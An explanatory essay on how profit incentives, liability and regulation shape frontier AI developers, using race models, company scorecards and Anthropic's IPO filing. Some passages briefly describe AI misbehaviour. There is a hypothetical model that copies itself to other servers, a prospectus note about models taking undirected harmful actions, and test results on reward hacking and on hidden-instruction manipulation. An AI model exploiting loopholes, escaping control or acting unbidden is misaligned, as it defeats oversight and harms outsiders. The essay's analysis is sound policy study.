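# Profit incentives and regulation in AI development: when the rules decide the outcome

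## Profit, rules and the question of what steers AI

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are general-purpose models, which are programs trained on enormous quantities of text and other data. They answer questions, write computer code and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Few organisations can afford to build one. Those that do are known as frontier developers, and they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. These companies compete for customers and capital, and governments are deciding how strictly to regulate them. Much of the debate is about how far the pursuit of profit already pushes developers towards AI that is safe for everyone else, and what law can add where it does not.

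Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives the clearest picture of AI finances because it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public and had to disclose its accounts. It took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of the year, much of it from businesses, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. It carries no advertising, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Most of its $104 billion net loss over the same nine months was a paper charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares. Its operating loss for the first half of the year was only $693 million, according to press reports collected by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*. The company's spending commitments bear more on how it will behave than its net loss does. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing, which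 is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter pace, so it has to grow very fast to pay for them.

### Two ways of steering a developer

Profit steers AI developers through customers and investors, who can withhold money. Business customers want models that follow instructions, and Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, suggest that competition to sell coding assistants may be enough to produce more controllable AI. Concern for reputation pushes developers in the same direction. The policy analyst Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects them to rely heavily on their reputations when selling to corporate clients, especially in regulated industries. Investors look at other things, such as a company's finances. Some valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in October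 2026, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, after it showed them some of its financial information, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026).

A hospital that buys a model will notice bad answers and can switch to another supplier. A stranger who loses his savings in a fraud that someone else ran with the model doesn't have that option, because he was never a customer. His loss is a third-party harm, meaning harm to people who are neither the company nor its customers. The company does not bear such losses unless a rule makes it pay.

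A rule is a binding requirement in a statute, regulation or licence, with a legal consequence for breaking it. A voluntary commitment is a company's promise that no authority can enforce as such. What begins as a voluntary commitment can later become a legal requirement. Several developers voluntarily published safety frameworks setting out which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires certain developers to disclose such a framework, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

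Governments can also get companies to do what they want without a rule. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, when the White House pressed Anthropic over the release of a model, it had no specific authority to block the release and no thresholds for deciding when to block one. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, though this would have worsened its relations with the administration. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Ball makes a similar point about an executive order of June 2026, saying that a testing programme that was voluntary on paper had become a licensing regime in practice. Such pressure can change what a company does, but nobody can look up what it requires or appeal against it.

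### The law already inside the profit motive

The contrast between profit and rules is useful but incomplete, because developers earn all their profits within a legal system that includes contract and property law. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, a group that probably includes rival laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers. How much of a model's value its maker keeps, rather than losing to imitators, depends partly on whether courts will enforce those terms.

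Liability, the duty to pay for harm after it has happened, reaches further. In the United States it comes mainly from tort law, the mostly state-level law of wrongful injury, which Ball calls the country's default mechanism for governing frontier AI. He recounts that courts widened manufacturers' liability from the 1960s on, and that by the 1980s makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment were struggling to buy insurance at all. The federal government had to set up a separate compensation scheme to keep vaccine-making viable. Telephone companies also sought profit but had no such trouble, because the victim of a fraud committed by phone cannot sue the carrier.

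Liability also deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it could not pay for all the harm it might cause, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*).

Company law and disclosure law also influence AI developers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public mission. A separate trust will appoint a majority of its board. Anthropic's prospectus lists 88 risk factors over 93 pages. The first is that its models have misbehaved, "including by taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed". Securities law exists to protect people who buy shares, but the public also learns of such dangers through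 it.

A government that leaves AI to the market has therefore also chosen a set of rules, most of them old and written for other industries. The open questions are which rules should apply and how well they are designed.

### The competing positions

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat on the board of OpenAI, which its founders had set up as a non-profit with a primary duty to humanity. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) conclude that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments must regulate. Their evidence comes from a single company and a dispute that they lost, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board afterwards, rejected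 their account.

In Chicago Booth Review's *Can AI Even Be Regulated?* (2025), the economist Luigi Zingales repeats his colleague Oliver Hart's remark that the affair would have gone very differently in the state of Washington. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so Altman and some 600 employees could credibly threaten to leave and work elsewhere. If Hart is right, the commercial pressure that made the board give way depended on a particular labour law. Sendhil Mullainathan, the guest in the same conversation, says that even if OpenAI had behaved perfectly, that would not have stopped anybody else. His point supports Toner and McCauley's conclusion more strongly than their own story does.

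Ball argues that a single federal agency for AI would invite regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation towards its own interests. He worries at least as much about lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who all stand to lose business to AI and would have one place to lobby for slowing it down. He also opposes courts holding developers liable when customers misuse a model. Liability for negligence depends on what harm a company could reasonably have foreseen, and since intelligence goes into everything people do, he sees no natural limit to the harms a developer could be expected to foresee.

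Ball's alternative is private governance. A government commission licenses several private bodies, which write safety standards and compete for developers' business. If a developer opts in, the body audits it every year. In return, the developer gains protection from tort claims over misuse by its users, but loses that protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. If the commission finds a private body negligent, it can revoke the body's licence, and every developer the body certified immediately loses protection. This threat is meant to stop developers from flocking to the laxest body. Ball took the idea largely from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) presents it as a cure for two deficits: legislatures cannot turn law into technical requirements fast enough, and an industry that sets its own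 standards takes decisions about values away from the public.

Ball still sees a role for law. He writes that any sound regime must make developers bear, to some meaningful extent, the costs they impose on others. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, from Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the paper, also rejects leaving companies to govern themselves, because the regulator and the regulated would be the same party. Critics answer that the bargain undermines itself. One argues in The Dispatch that developers will opt in only if they fear liability, which gives supporters a reason to keep liability law bad, and that a government that hands the work to private bodies gradually loses the ability to do it. After writing the paper, Ball joined OpenAI to build its policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

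A weaker version of the idea is already law. In September 2026 California created a class of state-credentialed private verifiers. Developers do not have to hire one, but an audit can help reduce their liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A bill in Congress from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would make verification compulsory for the most powerful models, as the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* notes with approval. A federal law can also override state laws on the same matter, which lawyers call pre-emption.

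Bryan and Teodoridis, who teach management, think both sides overrate regulation as the force that shapes technology. Customers, rivals and academic science shape it too. They worry about two opposite mistakes. If liability is too heavy, firms innovate too little, because they pay for the failures and collect only part of the social value of the successes. If rewards are large and liability is absent, firms race, because being first is worth so much that each developer gains by cutting precautions. Regulators also know little about what is coming. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, in 2021, did not mention large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Bryan and Teodoridis therefore favour liability after the fact, and would restrict developers in advance only for harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable. Ball shares their doubts about regulators but draws nearly the opposite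 conclusion about courts. The disagreement is partly about whether judges and juries can put a sensible price on the misuse of a general-purpose technology.

Mariana Mazzucato and Fausto Gernone think the choice between profit and rules is too narrow. In Project Syndicate's *Governments Must Shape AI’s Future* they argue that the incentives around AI favour rent extraction, in which large companies place themselves between other people and take a profit at their expense. They think regulation is necessary but cannot fix this, because restrictions only limit what companies have already chosen to build, so governments should help to design the systems and shape the markets. The legal scholar Katharina Pistor (2024) supports them with an argument about what private firms deserve, noting that they regularly build on publicly funded research. But a government that failed to foresee language models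 in 2021 may be no better at choosing directions for AI than at writing prohibitions. Mazzucato and Gernone are still closer than their tone suggests to Bryan and Teodoridis, who also think that safety research may be easier to encourage outside the private sector.

### Whether capitalism is the cause

Some critics argue that better drafting of rules doesn't address the underlying problem, which is capitalism itself. They argue that very large companies need more powerful and more profitable models, while civil society wants models to respect values that reduce profit, and the companies have the money. Pistor writes that the purpose of profit-seeking corporations is financial returns, not human progress.

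The usual counterexample is the Soviet Union, which had no shareholders but still built nuclear and biological weapons. Its safety record includes the escape of anthrax from a military laboratory at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986. In China today, the state sets many of the AI industry's priorities and directs or provides part of the investment. Security, growth and rivalry with other countries would push almost any government towards powerful AI.

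The reply refutes the claim that profit is the only cause of dangerous technology, but profit probably still speeds up AI development, even if it did not start the contest. The leading AI developers are all corporations, because a firm that automates labour can keep the savings, while a government has to weigh growth and military advantage against stability and popular support, and has more reason to treat a danger to the public as its own problem. Both sides of the dispute also accept that private ownership raises capital for computing faster than a planning ministry would. The Soviet accidents are more useful to anyone drafting a rule. At both sites the state ran the facility and also supervised it, and removing the profit motive had not given anyone outside the power to halt operations.

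### When a rule determines the outcome

A rule determines the outcome when developers act differently because of it and harm falls as a result. Testing this requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the rule, which is harder than comparing this year with last. Companies will fully comply with a law that requires what their customers already insist on, but the law will not have changed their behavior. If models become easier to control because firms were competing over coding assistants, a control requirement passed in the same year will look like a success.

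Rules can also change what companies do without reducing harm, and Bryan and Teodoridis offer nuclear power as a warning. In the 1950s engineers were studying dozens of reactor types. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety regulation favoured the same designs. Industry complied, and light-water reactors came to dominate nuclear power worldwide, although specialists at the time did not consider them the most promising design for efficiency or safety. Nobody can know how many accidents the abandoned designs would have had, so the case shows only that the rules changed what companies built, not whether they reduced harm.

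Regulation can also shift harm from one technology to another. Bryan and Teodoridis cite an example from the economist Joshua Gans, in which one way of building AI has known benefits and harms and another is untested. If a rule penalizes the first, firms may switch to the second, which could turn out to be as dangerous and less useful. A full count of the rule's effects includes the harm it shifts elsewhere. Even a rule that determines the outcome may have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits.

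Anyone writing a rule for AI developers first has to work out which behaviour is already profitable. A numerical example of two competing developers, each free to be careful or to rush, can show much of this. The drafter also has to check how developers behave when safety is voluntary, and then choose an instrument: liability, insurance, a price on risk, disclosure, a licence, or a standard, which is a precaution or level of safety that the law requires before any harm occurs. The drafter must settle what the rule measures and whom it binds, usually by a threshold of computing power, revenue or capability, as well as who checks compliance and who pays for the checks. The expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance that the authorities find and punish a breach, has to exceed what a developer gains by breaking the rule. The drafter must also keep the industry from writing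 the rule and plan how to revise it.

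## Working out what profit rewards without a rule

A drafter can begin by listing the harms a model might cause and who would bear each one, since only customers can punish a developer by taking their business elsewhere. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) calls an accident that hurts customers a product accident and one that hurts third parties a non-product accident. Trout also separates small, frequent accidents from catastrophes, which are rare and sudden and cost more than $100 million.

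| | Customers bear the loss | Outsiders bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows a model's bad advice and comes to minor harm | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted material |
| Large and rare | A coding agent puts a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes |

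The columns overlap, because the owner of the crashed platform bought the coding agent but the people who depend on the platform did not. Trout also leaves out deliberate misuse, because the subject is insurance and nobody can insure against committing a crime. A drafter has to add it back, since the victims of fraud are often outsiders too.

### Harms that customers can punish

In the simplest economic models of product safety, buyers know how dangerous a product is and pay less for a more dangerous one. If a tool has a 1 per cent chance of doing 1,000 of damage to its owner, buyers will pay 10 less, and the seller gains by making it safe if that costs less than 10. The legal scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell use this reasoning to argue that the market can partly or even wholly replace liability. Trout thinks the reasoning holds for one familiar fault of language models, which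 is that they present invented claims as fact. This fault keeps companies from using the models where mistakes are expensive, so a developer that fixed it would win a lot of business.

The reasoning fails when buyers can't see the defect. Anyone can look up how often competing chatbots make things up, but few users know what a company does with their data. A business that builds a model into all its operations may not be able to foresee what could go wrong. Trout reports that in most theoretical work, the less buyers can tell about a product's safety, the further sellers' precautions fall below the efficient level. For each product accident, a drafter therefore has to ask whether a customer could have noticed the danger before paying.

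Many customers use a developer's model only through another company's product. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer questions. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training and then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency adds its own safety training before competing for customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency, not the provider, bears the cost.

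The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because having fewer accidents lowers an agency's costs and so helps it take sales from rivals. If there are five agencies whose products are halfway between unrelated and identical, and accident costs halve whenever the amount of safety data doubles, a rough calculation from Tsoy's formulas gives about one and a half times the safety data that would be best for the industry's profit. That is about 3 per cent less than would be best if consumers' gains from the market counted as well.

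The provider may spend too little on safety training, because the training improves every agency's product but the provider recovers only what it can win in bargaining over fees. The agencies might all gain by paying it to do more, but they negotiate one at a time and no such deal emerges. Stronger competition does not always help. It reduces each agency's profits and therefore the return on safety, so adding agencies to a small market can lower total safety spending. In a large market, adding agencies raises total safety spending again, because the provider's work serves all of them at once.

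These results depend on the assumption that someone in the supply chain pays for each accident. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and studies only minor errors that more training data can reduce, so the model belongs in the top left corner of the table. Even there, its favorable results are limited to what the agencies do. A legal minimum for safety never reduces investment in this model, though it does in a related one by Laufer and colleagues. A strict minimum can still drive the provider out of the market.

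### Safety that rivals share

Developers also underinvest in safety when their competitors get much of the benefit, as happens when safety protects the whole industry's reputation. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the American public and its regulators turned against nuclear power, and careful operators suffered along with the careless one. Trout recounts how the operators then began to police each other. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and issues report cards. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer and damaging evidence about both began to come out, other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle.

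Trout regards the institute as unusually effective self-regulation, but thinks it works partly because a federal regulator can still revoke a licence. The timing is also discouraging, because the operators built no effective system until after an accident, although they had known since 1975 that they would pay for each other's mistakes. That year Congress made every operator liable for a share of the losses from any very large accident, payable afterwards. AI developers are in a similar position, since a disaster at one could turn the public against all of them, while each developer keeps whatever it saves by cutting corners.

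Safety research has the same problem, because it costs a great deal at the start and rivals can copy the results. Developers pay for improvements that make today's products more reliable, but fundamental work on controlling much more capable systems may bring in no customers for years. In theory, fiercer competition makes this worse, because each firm has fewer sales over which to spread a fixed cost. The evidence from other industries is limited. A 1986 study found that firms in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted it.

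Trout works for an AI insurer and argues for compulsory insurance against catastrophes, so he has an interest in finding that the market falls short. But he also finds that insurers could do little about most product accidents because customers already push developers to prevent them, which is an inconvenient conclusion for someone who sells AI insurance.

### The two-developer example

In a simple example, two developers compete for a market worth 100, and each must decide whether to be careful or to rush. If both make the same choice, they split the market evenly and earn 50 each. If only one rushes, it earns 80 and the other earns 20. Each developer that rushes also runs a 10 per cent chance of an accident that costs it 100 and costs outsiders 1,000. On average, rushing therefore costs the developer 10 and outsiders 100.

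| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A earns 50, B earns 50, outsiders lose 0 | A earns 20, B earns 70, outsiders lose 100 |
| A rushes | A earns 70, B earns 20, outsiders lose 100 | A earns 40, B earns 40, outsiders lose 200 |

If B is careful, A earns 50 by being careful and 70 by rushing. If B rushes, A earns 20 by being careful and 40 by rushing. A therefore gains 20 by rushing in either case, and B faces the same figures. Both rush and earn 40 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had been careful, and they impose an expected loss of 200 on people who had no say.

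Rushing brings in 30 of extra revenue and costs the developer 10 in expected losses, so being careful becomes the better choice if the expected cost rises by more than 20. If an accident drove away so many customers that it cost the developer 350 instead of 100, the expected cost would be 35, rushing would lose 5, and both developers would be careful without any rule. But both would still rush if the harm to outsiders were 10,000 instead of 1,000.

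A shared reputation doesn't stop developers from rushing either. Suppose an accident at one developer costs each of them 100, as Three Mile Island hurt every nuclear operator. If both rush, each now earns 30, because it pays for its rival's accidents as well as its own. But each still earns 20 more by rushing, whatever the other does, because its own care doesn't prevent its rival's accidents. An agreement not to rush is therefore worth more to both developers, but each would gain just as much as before by breaking it.

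The example may even overstate how much a developer worries about an accident. Trout describes work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a firm more likely to go bankrupt from poor sales than from an accident takes too few precautions, because spending on safety makes bankruptcy from poor sales more likely. Studies of other industries have found that firms with low margins make less safe products or injure more of their workers. Anthropic's very large spending commitments expose it to this kind of pressure.

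The result depends most on how much business a developer wins by rushing. If a developer that rushed alone took 55 of the market instead of 80, it would gain 5 in revenue but lose 10 in expected accident costs, so it would have no reason to rush. The developers in the example also choose only once, without seeing what the other does. The formal models of AI races change one or both of these assumptions.

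### How the size of the prize changes the risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early model of an AI race in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each of several teams chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and more safety lowers its score in the race. The team with the highest score wins, and its level of safety is the chance that the world avoids a disaster. A disaster leaves every team with nothing. The model also includes enmity, which measures how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. A team that considers them equally bad loses nothing by risking a disaster to win, while a team that considers a rival's victory less bad has a reason to be more careful. Each team's cuts to safety encourage the others to cut further. These results depend mostly on the assumption that one team takes everything and only the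 winner's precautions affect the chance of a disaster.

Developers in such a race have reason to go too fast both because they want the prize and because they bear only part of the danger they create. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate these motives. Three developers each choose what share of their computing to spend on making models more capable, from the time AI automates machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human experts in every field. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning the commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

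Gan then asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a developer accepted it. The danger here is cumulative hazard, which is roughly the monthly risks added together. With *N* developers the answer is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The first term contains *N* because each developer counts only one *N*th of the danger it adds, so the reduction must be *N* times larger to be worth its while. The second term is the value of taking the prize from someone else. With three developers, *r* at 0.25 per cent, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half, the first term is 0.75 per cent and the second 7.5 per cent, about 8.3 per cent in all. If one rule bound all three developers, nobody could gain on a rival by speeding up, and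 they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 per cent.

| Gan's scenario | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 75% |
| Each bears all the danger it adds, but still competes for the prize | 3.1% | 33% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule sets the pace for all three | 0.06% | 6% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 53% |
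| Four or five developers race | 95% | 81% |

These figures depend on chosen inputs and are not forecasts. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three racing developers would spend half their computing on research. That choice largely determines how important the prize looks. The prize's apparent importance also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing its dependence on speed closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule if Gan does this first, but only 39 per cent if each developer already bears all the danger it adds. Because the two causes multiply each other, a rule can cut the risk a long way by dealing with either. A rule that deals with neither achieves less. When Gan makes every developer spend 25 per cent of its computing on safety instead of 5 per cent, the developers respond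 by racing harder, and the risk falls only from 75 to 53.6 per cent.

Adding developers makes the race faster in this model, partly because each brings its own computing and accounts for a smaller share of the total danger, which stays the same at any given pace. If each new developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, individual developers may slow down, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five developers. Gan also reports that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the industry shifts towards speed when they divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms.

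Gan's most surprising result is that if every developer published its discoveries about capability immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace the common rule would set. Copying, which makes safety research unprofitable, would also make racing unprofitable. Real companies publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals read what they publish, so the result is more a theoretical limit than a policy. Gan also leaves out losses to the public, so the common rule is the best arrangement for developers, but not necessarily for the public.

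### When developers slow down without a rule

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a slowdown if their rivals joined it. The developers in Gan's model can't act on such a wish, because each sets its pace once and never reacts to the others. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that watch each other and decide when to stop for good. Going further raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

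A firm in this model compares the rate at which further development raises its profits with the rate at which it risks losing everything. If another month of development would raise profits by 3 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of losing everything, the firm continues even if its rival has stopped at the same level. If the chance is 5 per cent, it prefers to stop, provided that its rival stops too. When each firm sees immediately what the other has done, neither develops past the point where the two rates are equal. Both may race until disaster if they learn of each other's actions slowly enough, or if each thinks it too likely that the other will never stop. Better monitoring can do harm when trust is moderate, because it makes waiting for the rival to stop first less risky.

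In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady speed. Disaster can occur only when the most advanced model is ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When it is high, only restraint is stable. A rule therefore makes the most difference at low and intermediate risk, where the firms race or may race without one.

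A risk that counts as low in this model can still be alarming. Suppose that racing would raise both firms' profits by 20 per cent a year and that safety research advances at half the speed of an all-out race. Keeping pace with safety research then gives profit growth of 10 per cent a year. If the yearly risk of disaster is constant once the firms get ahead of safety research, racing together is more profitable whenever that risk is below 10 per cent. Few governments would let an industry run a 9 per cent yearly risk of a disaster that also killed members of the public, but in this model two firms that trusted each other completely would take it, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted society's losses.

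Firms must also be able to see each other's progress. Suppose that the two developers in the earlier example face the same choice every year, and that each will rush for ever once it sees the other rush. A developer that rushes first earns 70 instead of 50 this year, and 40 instead of 50 in every later year. It will stay careful if it values next year's profit at two-thirds or more of this year's. If its rival needs an extra year to find out, that threshold rises to about 82 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh reach the same conclusion about companies that keep their most capable models private for a time, because the delay lets a company that cheats build a bigger lead. The threat of future rushing is also a weak deterrent if whoever arrives first wins the market for good.

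In both models, the firms know how large the risk is and agree about it. Real developers disagree, which adds a danger, unrelated to profit, that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If many well-meaning groups each judge separately whether a step is safe, the most optimistic one takes it. The more groups there are, the more likely it is that at least one is badly wrong.

### People in a laboratory race

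In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of players compete in a race. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

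Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum was 90 per cent as when it was 60, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose more safely at the higher maximum, and that attitudes to risk would help to explain who chose what.

In an analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, players were more likely to choose unsafe development when their opponent had just done so, with odds nearly twice as high in the fullest statistical models. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but this result is less certain because it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026)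 gives the same game to language models and reports in its title that they adopt "extreme policies", so they are poor stand-ins for people when testing how a rule would work.

Each player's unsafe choices in the experiment endanger only that player, so it tests the effect of racing without any risk to outsiders. People took large risks with their own winnings to keep up. Company boards have lawyers and more time to think than players in a short game. But if they behave at all similarly, making accidents more expensive for a developer may deter it less than the two-developer example implies, and evidence that its rivals are being careful may have a larger effect.

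## Checking how AI developers behave when safety is voluntary

If competition pushes developers as strongly as the race models suggest, their promises should be weakest where keeping them would reduce sales. Three assessments of companies help to check this. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares what companies had published with what they promised the US government in 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much developers disclose about their AI models and their business. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts graded companies' overall safety practices for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

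| | Wang and colleagues | Wan and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns a good score | Public evidence of keeping a promise | Public disclosure | Reviewers' approval of safety practices |
| Companies and indicators | 16 companies, 30 indicators | 13 companies, 100 indicators | 9 companies, 37 indicators |
| Highest | OpenAI, 83.3% | IBM, 95 out of 100 | Anthropic, 2.66 out of 4.3 (C+) |
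| Average | 53.3% | 41 | 1.27 |
| Lowest | Apple, 13.3% | Midjourney and xAI, 14 | Mistral, 0.33 (F) |

### What the scores measure

Fifteen companies made the 2023 promises, and Apple joined them a year later. The eight promises included attacking their own models to find dangers, protecting the models from theft and reporting what the models can do. Wang and colleagues turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two team members independently scored every company and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest.

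All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Companies scored lowest, averaging 17 per cent, on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that anyone who steals them can use to run it. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but the company scores it lists fit the lower figure.) Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar imbalance, with frontier developers rarely reporting results on tests of responsible behaviour.

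Companies may protect their weights better than their poor score for this indicates. Weights are a developer's most valuable property, so it has good reason to guard them even without a promise. Only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything, so a zero may mean that a company kept its precautions secret. Other scores may be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

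The study also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent, compared with 44.6 per cent for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises simply suited the early signers' business practices better. The White House set up no monitoring, and Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making such promises report within about six months on what they did to keep them.

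The transparency index, which has run for longer, rose from an average of 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 41 in 2025, but the last two figures are hard to compare. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several of the others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, all of which did badly. Without those four, the 2025 average is about 49. Some signs of decline do not depend on the scoring. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

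This index offers some evidence that market pressure can encourage transparency. Developers that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the data, computing and labour behind their models. Corporate buyers may insist on this information, although a company like IBM may also have less to lose by revealing it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues think that these companies want to avoid a bad score but have no incentive to earn a very good one, and that market forces will not improve disclosure on many of the least transparent topics.

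The Future of Life Institute's grades are broader and rely more on judgement. Seven experts weighed the indicators as they saw fit, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The best grade for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of far more capable systems, was D+. The institute says it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Two of its indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, neither of which makes a model safer.

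Tests of AI models suggest that a company can describe an unsafe model in full and say little about a safe one. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, began publishing the tests in December 2026, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8 per cent of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. But two other Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they process. Models whose weights anyone can download were generally easier to manipulate, even though their developers score higher for transparency on average. Gray Swan says it funds these tests itself, but its chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

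### A promise to pause

A promise to stop is the most costly one a developer can make, and Anthropic made it in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the safety frameworks. The policy sorted models into levels of danger and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic would pause if its ability to build more capable models outran its ability to put the matching safeguards in place.

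Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The new policy relies instead on published safety plans and risk reports.

The argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops and the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic's share prospectus also warns that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures and that its own approach may not fully deal with the resulting risks, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. In Gan's calculations, by contrast, having one fewer developer reduces the danger, since a race between two is less dangerous than one among three. But Gan treats all developers as equally dangerous, while the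 argument for continuing assumes that the one that stops would have been the safest.

Critics replied that a promise that gives way under competition was never worth much. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost", and the institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change. One of the reviewers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's change does not go that far, because it withdrew a promise to stop but did not commit the company to continue. Russell was writing about the whole industry, however, and the institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system began to erode before governments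 had put anything durable in its place.

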